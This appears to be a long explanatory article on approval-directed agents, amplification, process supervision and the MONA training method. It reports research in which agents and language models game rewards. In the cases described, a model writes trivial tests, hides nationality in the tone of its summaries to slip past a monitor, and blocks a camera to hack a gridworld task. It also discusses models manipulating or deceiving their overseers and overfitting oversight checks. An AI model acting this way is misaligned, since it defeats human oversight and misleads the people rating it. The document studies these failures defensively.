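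In the bedroom, the owner would now rate what the robot proposes to do instead of a picture of the result. She gives "push the clothes under the bed" a 3 instead of a 9, because the description includes what the picture hid. For the crates, she has to judge whether the stack will stand, so any forecast error is now hers and not the world model's. She may notice the blocked exit if she thinks for long enough, and a hypothetical owner has plenty of time. If she gets all of this right, the robot carries out plan A. But suppose there is also a plan E, which hangs shelves from the ceiling beams. The robot has measured the beams and knows they will hold, so the plan is worth 9. The owner doesn't trust the beams and would rate it 5, so the robot still chooses plan A and she gets a room worth 7.

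### What Christiano claimed for the proposal

Plan E illustrates the main drawback of approval-directed agents, which Christiano acknowledged. Arthur does something only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

Christiano gave several reasons why this limit might be less severe than it sounds. Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical, so he can spend far longer on each decision than would be practical if he had to make it, and he can use computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, instead of its final move. If Hugh thinks hard about each of billions of small decisions, the whole system can be much smarter than he is. The limit then applies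 to each decision but not to their combined result, so Hugh can no longer be sure he would approve of that result.

As with Christiano's function U′, the main attraction is that Hugh judges actions, which are much easier to evaluate than whole worlds. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote about a year later, compares us judging a distant future to the first farmers trying to evaluate our world. As Arthur becomes more capable, Hugh can approve of gradually replacing himself with a better-equipped overseer.

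Christiano also claimed that the design avoids *lock-in*. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal may never correct it, because by its own standards the goal is right. It can get stuck in the same way with a bad method of handling infinite values or bad starting assumptions about the world. Arthur, by contrast, changes his own reasoning, or even his overseer, if Hugh would approve. Likewise, when told to shut down, Arthur does so if Hugh would rate that action highest, even if Arthur believes he could serve Hugh better by staying on.

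The third claim is that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". Christiano's example is an apathetic Hugh who evaluates proposals only superficially. The resulting agent behaves carelessly, but it doesn't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values against his will. Christiano argued that Hugh would soon notice the mistake, unless he had approved of actions that hide it.

That exception may be more common than it sounds. An apathetic owner who gives a 9 to any plan that leaves the floor clear approves of hiding the mess without meaning to reward concealment. Careless ratings favour actions that look fine at a glance, including those whose faults are hard to see. The claim holds up better if we compare the two agents after the owner finds out. A robot whose goal is a clear-looking floor has a reason to stop her changing that goal. An approval-directed robot chooses its next action by what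 she would say about it, so it lets her correct it if she would rate accepting correction highly. This may not help if the damage is already permanent.

### Why ratings need magnitudes

Hugh also has to decide how to rate actions. If he follows the obvious rule of giving the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur will take the action most likely to be the best, however bad it is when it isn't. Christiano illustrated this with a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it. Arthur also thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will collapse, so he expects Hugh to give crossing a 1 if the bridge is safe and a 0 if it isn't. Crossing therefore has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across despite the 1% chance of killing his passengers.

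Christiano suggested two remedies and thought Hugh should probably use both. The first is to rate the action by what Arthur knew, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. The second is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad the possible results are. Suppose Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and staying put 0.999 whether or not the bridge would have held. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur stays put. He would cross only if the chance of a collapse were below 0.1%.

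The second remedy works only if Hugh can distinguish 0.999 from 1. If his ratings vary by about 0.05 from one occasion to the next, he would have to average around 2,500 of them to reduce the uncertainty to 0.001. The first remedy doesn't need such fine distinctions, but it requires Hugh to find out what Arthur believed.

### Learning approval from examples

Arthur also needs a way to predict Hugh's ratings. If he had a system that could answer questions in ordinary language, he could ask it what Hugh would say about each action after a few hours' thought. Christiano considered a harder case too, in which Arthur can learn only from examples.

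In that version, Arthur models both what he will observe at each time T and a quantity approval_T(a), the approval of action a at that time. At each step he takes the action with the highest expected approval_T(a) and records his next observation. Hugh can enter a value for any action at any past time, including actions that Arthur didn't take, and Arthur updates his model. A clever Arthur will work out that approval_T(a) is whatever number Hugh later enters.

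Christiano compared this with AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that predicts its future rewards and plans to maximize them. AIXI would take control of its rewards if it could. Christiano wrote that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". Arthur compares actions by how much approval each would get, whereas AIXI compares them by the future rewards they would lead to.

Suppose action X puts Hugh in such a good mood that he adds 0.2 to every rating he enters. Without the mood, he would rate X at 0.5 and an alternative Y at 0.6. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive compares 0.7 for doing X with 0.6 for doing Y, and does X. Arthur ignores how his choice would change the ratings, so he uses the same estimate h of the chance that the mood will have affected them for both actions. X then has an expected rating of 0.5 + 0.2h and Y has 0.6 + 0.2h, so he does Y whatever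 h is. Decoupled approval is a training method based on the same idea.

The protection fails if manipulation changes the order of the ratings. Suppose an unmanipulated Hugh rates X at 0 and Y at 1, but doing X would make him rate X at 1 and Y at 0. If Arthur thinks he will do X with probability h, the expected rating is h for X and 1 − h for Y, so he does X if h is above one half. Whether he expects to manipulate Hugh or leave him alone, he does what he expects, and the formula doesn't determine which. Uesato and colleagues found a similar problem in decoupled approval, where tampering that raises only its own rating can reinforce itself.

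Christiano described a case of this kind in which someone other than Hugh enters false ratings. The ratings influence what Arthur does as soon as he expects them, and in the worst case his changed behaviour gives that person the chance to enter them. Christiano called the learning version promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

### Putting the rater inside the planner

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) places approval-directed agents in a series of attempts to stop AI systems from *wireheading*, or getting a high reward by interfering with whatever produces it. An agent that predicts its future reward has a reason to interfere. An agent that scores each plan with its present utility function doesn't, because that function gives a low score to the plan of changing it to return high scores. But if the function measures how much a person likes the plan, the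 agent can still manipulate the person. Approval-directed agents bring the person into the planning as well.

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, gives the example of the plan "brainwash the human". (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's method for training such agents.) This plan scores well if the human will evaluate its results, because the human will be brainwashed by then, but it scores badly if the current human evaluates the plan itself.

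Byrnes thinks something like this happens in people. Someone who takes pride in being honest usually admires at least one other person who values honesty. He would love her approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking her into thinking he is honest, even if he is sure he could. When he considers the trick, he imagines her being appalled. Other motives may outweigh this, but her imagined reaction has effectively become part of how he evaluates plans, and this protects her from manipulation. Byrnes takes this as evidence that the arrangement can coexist with a powerful general intelligence.

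It is evidence that the arrangement is possible, but not that anyone knows how to build it. Byrnes develops two problems that Demski had identified. No human can rate the billions or trillions of plans that an advanced system would consider, so the rater inside the planner has to be a learned imitation, and something has to keep it accurate. The imitation also knows only what the human knows. If the AI is designing new nanotechnology, it may consider an experiment on something no human has a concept for, and the imagined human has no basis for rating it. A reader commented on the post that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes replied that he has no plan for building such an AI and was only trying to understand one mechanism.

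### Whether the agent exploits errors in the ratings

Arthur can still choose actions that Hugh is wrong about. Each rating is the action's true value plus Hugh's error, so choosing the highest-rated action selects for both, just as it did with whole plans. Plan B is no longer a problem if its description mentions the bed, but Arthur can instead choose another action that sounds sensible and isn't.

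Rating small actions one at a time reduces the selection pressure. Suppose the robot chooses among ten small actions at each of 100 steps, and one action in 10,000 fools the owner. It compares 1,000 actions, so the chance that at least one of them fools the owner is 9.5%. The same choices make 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a search over whole sequences could compare far more options, and it could pick one because the owner overrates the combination. A single bad step may also do less damage than a bad plan, since the owner can respond before the next one. But a 9.5% chance is still high if one bad step can cause a disaster.

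*Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that a system trained on Hugh's ratings has an incentive to produce actions that distort his judgement just by being shown to him. The simplest case is a persuasive letter, which Hugh has to read in order to rate. Christiano noted that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

In the original proposal, Christiano had already granted that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh overrates because he doesn't understand them. Christiano's answer was to make the agent approval-directed on the inside as well. Such an agent runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it, not because the result will help it earn a high rating. It wouldn't search for proposals that Hugh would misjudge, because Hugh would disapprove of the search.

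The later essay describes two ways to organise an agent's internal decisions. In the first, the agent makes every internal decision to raise V(a), the approval of the action it finally takes. In the second, each internal decision i has its own approval function V_i, which ranks the options for that decision. Only the second takes into account Hugh's approval of how the agent thinks. Neither applies at the lowest level, because a program that checked whether Hugh approves of moving a number from one register to another would have to move more numbers to find out. At that level the agent follows rules that someone chose earlier.

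Christiano's answer works fairly well against deliberate exploitation. A search for the owner's blind spots is much easier to recognise as bad than the polished proposal it would produce. The owner needs to be able to see and understand the robot's reasoning, but she doesn't have to find the blind spot herself.

Rating actions instead of outcomes doesn't stop a robot from selecting a bad plan because it has the best predicted rating. Suppose the robot lists 10,000 ways to tidy the room, predicts the owner's rating for each and carries out the one with the highest prediction. She approves of all three steps, since they are what she asked for. If one plan in 10,000 fools her on average, the robot still carries out such a plan 63% of the time, even though it never searched for mistakes in her ratings. To prevent this, she would have to disapprove of the third step, so she would already need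 to understand Goodhart's law and tell the robot to choose more cautiously.

The ratings of internal steps can also be wrong. An agent may take billions of steps per second, so nearly all the ratings have to come from a learned imitation of Hugh, and a system that always picks the top-rated step also selects for the imitation's errors. Training is another difficulty, because the usual way to train a neural network adjusts all of its internal steps to improve the final output. *Abstract approval-direction* treats this as a crude version of the second way of organising an agent, and warns that if it is too crude, it may amount to the first. Christiano didn't think even the first would be very dangerous. But he had said that probably the most important question to follow up was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. His answer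 therefore removes one source of the Goodhart effect, if Hugh can follow the agent's reasoning, and leaves the others. Alex Turner goes further in his objection to *grader-optimization* and questions whether a planner should aim at high ratings at all.

### Whether approval is easy to predict

In another essay on Arbital, Christiano used the name *act-based agents* for approval-directed agents and two similar kinds of agent. An approval-directed agent does what the user would most approve of, an imitation learner does what the user would tell it to do, and a narrow value learner does what the user would prefer it to do. All three try to do what the user wants done now, rather than pursue a distant goal of their own.

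Christiano argued that approval-directed agents tolerate large errors about what people want. An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that the user won't approve of being killed. If its model of the user is wrong but not wildly wrong, it will still do things like consult the user and avoid manipulating them, which corrects the model over time. He compared the behaviours that are good enough to a huge crater with the right behaviour at its centre, where developers only have to land somewhere inside.

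In the comments, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A system that learns to predict people would look for general rules, and one plausible rule is that people take and approve of actions that maximise expected utility. The system would use its own version of what counts as utility and how to reason about alternatives, which would differ from a real person's. In some situation, the action that scores highest by the learned rule might be to kill the users, and the system would predict that they approve.

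Christiano replied that this is plainly a bad prediction, and that it looks comically bad to a human. He saw the remaining question as how hard it is for a system to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. People may find this obvious only because they are people predicting other people, but he still thought it pretty easy to predict that a person won't generally endorse an action that kills them.

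Ryan Carey, who later tested quantilizers, replied that the crater argument seems right if the system samples its actions from roughly the distribution of things people do. But if it optimises over all possible actions, he expected it to find extreme cases that nobody foresaw, some of which could be catastrophic.

Carey's point holds even if the predictor is almost always right. Suppose asking the user always has a predicted rating of 0.8, and the predictor is right about all but one of 10,000 possible actions, a bad one that it rates at 0.95. If no good action has a predicted rating above 0.95, the agent takes the bad action instead of asking. Christiano's reply covers obviously deadly actions, and it seems convincing for those. But an action can also be deadly in a way its description doesn't reveal. Even a perfect prediction of the user's approval wouldn't prevent that, because the user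 would approve.

### Keeping the overseer informed

All act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, so Christiano wanted users to keep up with their AI systems, though he didn't think they had to be quite as smart. It would be enough if a person, with help from other AI systems, could evaluate in a few days a decision that the AI makes in seconds.

Christiano illustrates what the overseer needs to know with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. An AI has to pick a box, and its evidence makes it 90% sure that the diamond is in box A. Suppose the overseer knows less and, because of a misleading label, gives box B a 70% chance. She would rate picking B higher, so the AI picks B and has only a 10% chance of finding the diamond. Even if she doesn't know where the diamond is, predicting her judgement works as well for the AI as predicting the diamond's location if she has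 at least the AI's evidence and has thought about it for at least as long.

*Informed oversight* is the problem of giving an overseer everything relevant that the agent knows. The bridge example depends on solving it, since Hugh can't rate Arthur's decision by what Arthur knew unless he finds out what that was. Christiano's first post suggested giving Hugh time and tools to examine Arthur's thoughts, or letting Arthur change how he thinks only in ways that people can still understand. It also suggested that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him in high-stakes situations even when Arthur already knows the answer, because the habit would protect them both when Arthur wrongly thinks he knows. The difficulties of eliciting latent knowledge apply here too, because the overseer most needs the agent's knowledge where she can't check it.

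### Amplification

*Amplification* is Christiano's method for making the overseer more capable along with the agent. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines the amplification operator Amp(M) as a human who answers questions with access to a model M. In *imitative amplification*, developers train M to give the same answers as Amp(M). The improved M is a better assistant to the human, which makes Amp(M) more capable, and the developers train M again.

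With unlimited data and computing power, this process approaches what Christiano called HCH, "Humans Consulting HCH", a huge tree of people who answer questions by passing parts of them to other people. Whether HCH is safe depends on what those people do. Hubinger hopes that developers can make it safe by controlling what they do and ensuring that all of the tree's optimisation power comes from humans.

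*Approval-based amplification* trains M to maximise the approval of Amp(M) instead of copying it. The first model, a weak assistant, helps a human rate the second, the second helps the human rate the third, and so on. In principle, the overseer is always a person plus the latest model. Hubinger sees two possible gains. A rating may teach a model more than a comparison with a human answer, since it is usually easier to recognise good work than to produce it. The model may also come up with ideas no human would have had.

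However, the limit of this process is a different tree, in which people alternate with models that have learned to win their overseers' approval. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe, and sees a distinct possibility that the models win approval with ideas that sound convincing but are bad. Developers will notice if the bad ideas fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, approval-based training will look better than it is. Gaming can also build up over the rounds, because a model that misleads its overseer in a lasting way would then help to rate its successors. If each round had a 2% chance of producing such a model, the chance of at least one in 20 rounds would be 33%.

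Hubinger therefore combines approval with *relaxed adversarial training*, in which M also learns to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability that M would do something catastrophic. Applying this penalty throughout training could keep the model from becoming deceptive, whereas occasional inspections might come too late because a model that is already deceptive can hide it. Proving that a model isn't deceptive may be too difficult, so Hubinger suggests that the overseer check a simpler property, *myopia*. A myopic model chooses its output by some fixed standard and ignores the output's consequences. Approval suits a myopic model because each rating concerns a single step.

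The penalty is a rating too, so a model can learn to satisfy it without being safe. Hubinger calls this overfitting the oversight signal, and describes models that pass the check without meeting its condition because their inner workings have become so obscure. Approval-based training may make this problem worse than imitation would, because it directly rewards M for fooling the human. It could also reduce the problem, if training makes M a more informative assistant to the overseer. Hubinger doesn't settle which effect is larger, and the paper has no experiments that could. One variant removes most of the incentive to persuade. Before seeing the model's answer, the human writes down what she would have done, and then she rates the answer by how closely it matches. The process then approaches HCH again, but the model is no longer rewarded for ideas that she wouldn't have had.

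Byrnes rejects amplification. He has never believed these training methods would work very well, and he doubts they would produce AI powerful enough to matter for the most serious risks. He wants to keep the approval-directed idea without them, but then he has no way to keep the imagined overseer competent.

### When the rating depends on results

Even with a competent overseer, whether she rates an action before or after seeing what it led to can determine which theory of rational choice the agent follows. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, shows this with Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has set out two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent can take just the opaque box or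 both.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news. An agent that takes one box can expect an average of $900,000, and one that takes both can expect $101,000, so the agent should take one. In *causal decision theory*, only the action's effects matter. The money is already in place and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, so the agent should take both. Such puzzles may become practical for AI, because software often runs in many copies, and an agent whose copies face the same choice can infer from its own decision what they will do.

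Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows and rates each action by her estimate of the money it earned. In one version of the puzzle, she sees the money before rating the action, and in the other she sees only which boxes the agent took.

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | She sees the money | She sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
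| Causal | Evidential | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Both boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

If the overseer sees the money, her rating is the amount the agent gets, so the agent needs a lot of money to get a high rating, and it uses its own decision theory to choose. If she sees only the action, an evidential overseer rates taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A causal agent's choice can't change what is in the boxes, but it does cause the rating, so the agent takes one box. A causal overseer rates taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one, so either kind of agent takes both.

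Christiano had claimed that an approval-directed agent doesn't lock in a decision theory. Oesterheld shows that this holds only if the overseer rates the action without learning how it turned out. Once she looks at the results, the agent's own theory matters again, and if it is a bad one, her disagreement can't correct it. Oesterheld concludes that if she considers both the action and its results, the developers have to make her theory and the agent's match. The proof covers only single decisions by an agent known to follow either causal or evidential decision theory, and Oesterheld leaves open which of these, if either, describes real reinforcement-learning systems.

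Developers who want to leave such questions to the overseer should therefore have her assign ratings before she makes new observations of the world. Her ratings will then be less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses in an interview with Filan (2025), also trains an agent on a person's judgement of whether its actions are generally good. However, its purpose is to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps.

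## Approving each step without feedback from its results

Suppose the owner judges the bedroom from a photograph that the robot takes at the end. The robot first sets up the camera, either on a high shelf, where it captures the whole room, or low in a corner, where it captures one patch of floor. Then the robot tidies. The owner rates each step. She gives the high camera 1 point and the low one 0.5, because she sees no use for a photograph of one corner. With the high camera, the robot's best option is to tidy properly, which scores 7. With the low camera, it can leave the mess outside the frame and score 10.

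Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, 8 and 10.5, so the robot learns to put the camera in the corner. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. The hack is *multi-step* because the robot needs both steps to get the high reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method meant to prevent such hacks. With MONA, the robot compares only 1 with 0.5 when it places the camera, so it chooses the shelf and then tidies. This works even if the owner doesn't recognise the low camera as part of a trick, as long as she sees no point in putting it there.

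### Whose foresight the agent uses

Let s_i be the situation at step i, a_i the action, r the reward, T the last step, and γ the factor by which each later reward counts for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

Through the sum, later rewards affect earlier choices. *Myopic optimization* removes it and keeps only r(s_i, a_i). On its own, this would make a poor tidying robot, which would never fetch a laundry basket because carrying a basket earns nothing. MONA therefore maximises

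$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the *non-myopic approval*, the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The owner knows what a basket is for, so she approves of fetching one. The robot learns to act with foresight, but the foresight is hers. Christiano's approval-directed agents had the same aim, and MONA turns it into a training method.

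The rater can take as long as she likes and use any help, including the agent's own explanation, a language model's opinion or a research project, but she must not check what the action led to. If she waited for the photograph before rating the camera's position, the 10 points would count towards the first step again, and the robot would learn the trick.

MONA can in principle do better than imitating an expert. Suppose the approval of an action is the reward an expert would go on to earn if she took over afterwards. The agent then chooses an action at least as good as the expert's at every step, so it earns at least as much as she would. If the approval is instead the future reward under the best possible behaviour, the agent finds that behaviour. But "best" means best by the recorded reward, which in the bedroom example means the low camera. A rater who predicted the scores perfectly and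 approved accordingly would teach the agent the hack. MONA is safe only as far as the rater's approval reflects plans that she understands and wants.

### The three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same ratings, and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In one task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it had little left to learn.

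After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA received less reward but did better on the held-back tests. This comparison is based on ten runs of each method. MONA's ratings didn't reward broad tests either, so its tests probably stayed varied because nothing in training rewarded the model for narrowing them.

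In another task, the model summarised invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The model was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor deducted points when a summary mentioned or hinted at it. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

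The ordinarily trained model scored almost perfectly, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It conveyed nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $355 more than she spent described her finances favourably, while its summary for an otherwise identical English teacher emphasised how little she had left. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

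The monitor may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The result is therefore better evidence that training can create a code between one step and the next than that monitoring causes one.

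The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and the game ends when the camera sees a box go in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it can push in both if it first blocks the camera's view with a box. To set the approval, they calculated how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position, and in some runs they added random noise.

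The experiments also varied the horizon, or how many steps ahead the training counted rewards. An agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. When a hack took more steps to set up, the horizon could be longer without the agent learning to hack.

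A version with a neural network gave the clearest numbers. Ordinary training ended with an agent that hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also retrained an agent that had started out always blocking the camera. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed these percentages from the researchers' published data but did not repeat the full training, so this is not an independent replication.

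These tests are small, with only two steps in each language-model task, and the researchers designed every environment to contain a hack. They also built an auction game for two bidders in which they expected ordinary training to teach collusion. The bidders tried colluding but never settled on it, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent. MONA gives up recorded reward by design. It does better only where that reward is misleading, and would probably do worse on a task with a sound reward.

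### When results get into the approval

Optimising one step at a time is not enough if the approval depends on results. One variant of the loan task replaced the rater's opinion of a summary with the score a separate, fixed model got when it made the loan decision from that summary. The agent was still optimised only for its current step, but it went back to encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because a gloomy summary made the other model more likely to reject the application.

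Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of forming the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Applied to the bedroom, they are:

| How the owner decides whether to approve of a step | Steps the robot learns to take |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether it would help if she finished the job herself | Steps that she could make use of |
| She predicts whether it will help the robot finish | Steps whose use she can see |
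| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Steps that the forecaster expects to raise the score, perhaps by a trick |
| She finishes the job herself in a simulator and rates the result | Steps that help her, or that nudge her into completing a trick unawares |
| The robot finishes the job in a simulator and she rates the result | Any trick that works in the simulator |
| The robot finishes the real job and she rates the result | Any trick that works |

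Judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out, so approving a step based on a prediction of whether it will help the robot will probably often be the right choice. Using prediction markets to make these predictions is riskier than it looks. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden code in a summary and correctly forecast a high score. Their forecast would raise the summary's approval without anyone telling the rater why.

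In practice, a trained model would have to predict most of the approval scores. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two small models, one predicting whether the agent would behave as intended and the other whether it would hack. The approval score was the first probability minus the second. The best version never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show whether learned approval is safe. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that can't do the task can't cheat at it either. Heath makes this point and adds that most results come from single runs. The design also loses part of MONA's appeal, because MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise hacking, and training a model to predict hacking requires someone who can.

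### Hacks within a step, and good ideas nobody can follow

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that looked up each test's expected answer in a list. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself would have rewarded it. In the bedroom, if the robot proposes to "clear the floor" and the owner rates that a 9, the robot can carry out the plan by pushing everything under the bed.

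She could ask for smaller steps. "Lift the bedspread" followed by "push the clothes under the bed" would reveal the trick. But she would have more steps to rate, and it is harder to see how a tiny step contributes to the whole job. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the rater can judge accurately, but well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable system, that could mean very short steps.

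Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say in a blog post about *MONA* that the method offers no guarantees. Every step towards a hack might look good to the rater on its own. For example, if the owner likes close-up photographs and gives the low camera 1.2 points instead of 0.5, the robot puts it in the corner and then leaves the mess. A trained system may also have acquired goals that differ from its reward, and it could choose a step now that commits its later self to them. MONA doesn't reward such a step, but it doesn't rule it out.

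MONA also loses good ideas that the rater can't follow. In 2016, AlphaGo played move 37 in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A rater judging it beforehand would have marked it down, so MONA would probably never have taught it. The robot's plan for shelves on the ceiling beams is another example, because the owner distrusts it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and to consider MONA for future systems or where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable.

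### Supervising the process

MONA is part of an older debate about whether to train AI systems on their results or on the process that produces them. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, argued for supervising the process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, although nobody had watched a telescope like it succeed. Long-range forecasts and policy decisions also have to be judged by process, because their results arrive too late to learn from. And a system that is good enough at raising a measure of results may do so by compromising the sensors or institutions that produce the measure.

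Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that developers are constantly tempted to train on results, because they can nearly always improve a system on a given measure by adjusting all its parts together. After that, the parts no longer have a meaning that people can check. They hoped that a system supervised by process might avoid such changes by having one of its parts review each proposed change and reject any that made the system harder to understand. A reader of Ought's essay replied that maintainers under pressure to raise the measure would have little reason to include that part. Another thought that limited human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify the results better. The best answer in the discussion was that a system trained only on results may misbehave in new conditions, which its maintainers would want to avoid for their own sake.

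Rating each step doesn't by itself remove the incentive to hack. The ordinarily trained models in the MONA experiments also received a rating at every step. They learned to cheat because rewards from the second step also counted towards the first.

Shortly after the essay, the writer Holden Karnofsky described a version much closer to MONA. An AI thinks without access to the outside world, then proposes an action. People sometimes judge the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to it. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes (2023) accepted that this would stop one dangerous process, in which an AI grabs a little money or influence, nobody notices, and the better result reinforces the habit. But he thought it might also leave the AI unable to do anything significant.

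His main objection is that an auditor lacks the context to pick out the best step. If an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email a supplier about the tempering temperature of its steel bolts, an auditor who has not worked on the design can tell that the question is reasonable. To train the AI well, she would have to recognize that this email, out of perhaps a million similar ones, is the one that advances the project. The AI optimizes only for her verdict, so it won't make up for what she doesn't know.

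An AI might propose buying a $225 laser safety standard, saying it is unsure of a rule. It may already know the rule and be lying, since training rewards whichever proposal looks best to the auditor. So the AI learns to ask for information the auditor thinks it might lack, which may not be the information it needs.

Byrnes also expects such an AI to develop preferences about the distant future. To predict an auditor's verdict, it has to predict what she expects to happen, and wanting good results would usually help it please her. Training would leave these preferences in place until they conflicted with her verdicts, perhaps when it was too late to correct them. He warns that his view depends on future AI learning somewhat as brains do, and that good counter-arguments might exist.

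When MONA appeared, Byrnes asked whether it was the same idea, and one of its authors confirmed that it was. The discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues includes a partial reply. In both language-model tasks, true performance rose above its starting level, so agents can improve under MONA. If an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on the menu by mistake and the rater carelessly approves, the rater can still approve of going back at the next step. For long tasks, a person could judge AI debates about which next step is better. A commenter added that it must be easier to fool someone about the result of weeks of work than about a single step.

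The experiments show that the method can be useful for fairly simple tasks, but they don't settle the bolt supplier example. Their last step had a reward that could be checked, based on whether the program passed its tests or the loan decision was right, and much of the agents' improvement came from that check. In Byrnes's project, the auditor's opinion is the only feedback over hundreds of steps, while neither language-model task had more than two steps.

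### Approval before the result or ratings after a simulated one

Training on simulated hindsight, which Liang and colleagues tested on shopping advice, adds the information about results that MONA keeps out. The two methods address different weaknesses, and hindsight helps when the rater's forecast is wrong. After a simulated week in the bedroom, for example, the owner would know that there are clothes under the bed and that the ceiling shelves hold. If she has to judge the plans before seeing results, she gets both wrong, and the robot either hides the mess or never builds the shelves.

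The camera trick is a reason to prefer MONA. If the simulation ends with the photograph, the owner sees a spotless floor and gives the plan 10 points, which rewards the low camera along with every other step that led to the photograph. Simulating a week in the room would expose this trick, but a stronger planner could find sequences of steps whose harm appears after that week, or which change what she notices during it. It could also exploit errors in the simulator.

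Farquhar and colleagues regard the flattering advice in Liang's experiments as a single-step problem. They would rather have raters judge without seeing results and address single-step problems by giving raters better help, which they expect to be safer for systems much more capable than people. For the chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained, rating in hindsight looks like the better choice, because the harm came from one misleading conversation rather than a long plan. The case for MONA gets stronger as plans get longer and as the planner gets better at finding what the simulator or the rater would miss.

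In the discussion of computer-using agents, one MONA author recommended a compromise in which the rater sees the immediate result of each action. In the bedroom example, the owner could look around the room, including under the bed, as soon as the robot has cleared the floor. She would catch plan B, and the final photograph's score still wouldn't count towards the rating of the camera's position. She would miss problems that appear later, such as a stack of crates that falls over the next day.

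## Whether a planner should aim at the rating at all

Most of the remedies so far improve the ratings or weaken the search for high ones, but the robot still aims for a high rating. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a series of essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, that this aim is itself the mistake.

### An actor that wants high grades

Turner considers an AI with an *actor* that proposes plans and a *grader* that scores them. Suppose people who want diamonds build a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce, and they succeed completely in training the actor to want high scores. This actor doesn't value diamonds. It proposes diamond-making plans as long as those score best, but it prefers a worse plan if the grader mistakenly scores it higher. So it has a reason to look for plans that the grader misjudges. Turner calls this *grader-optimization*,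 meaning that the planner's main or only aim is a high score from an evaluation procedure.

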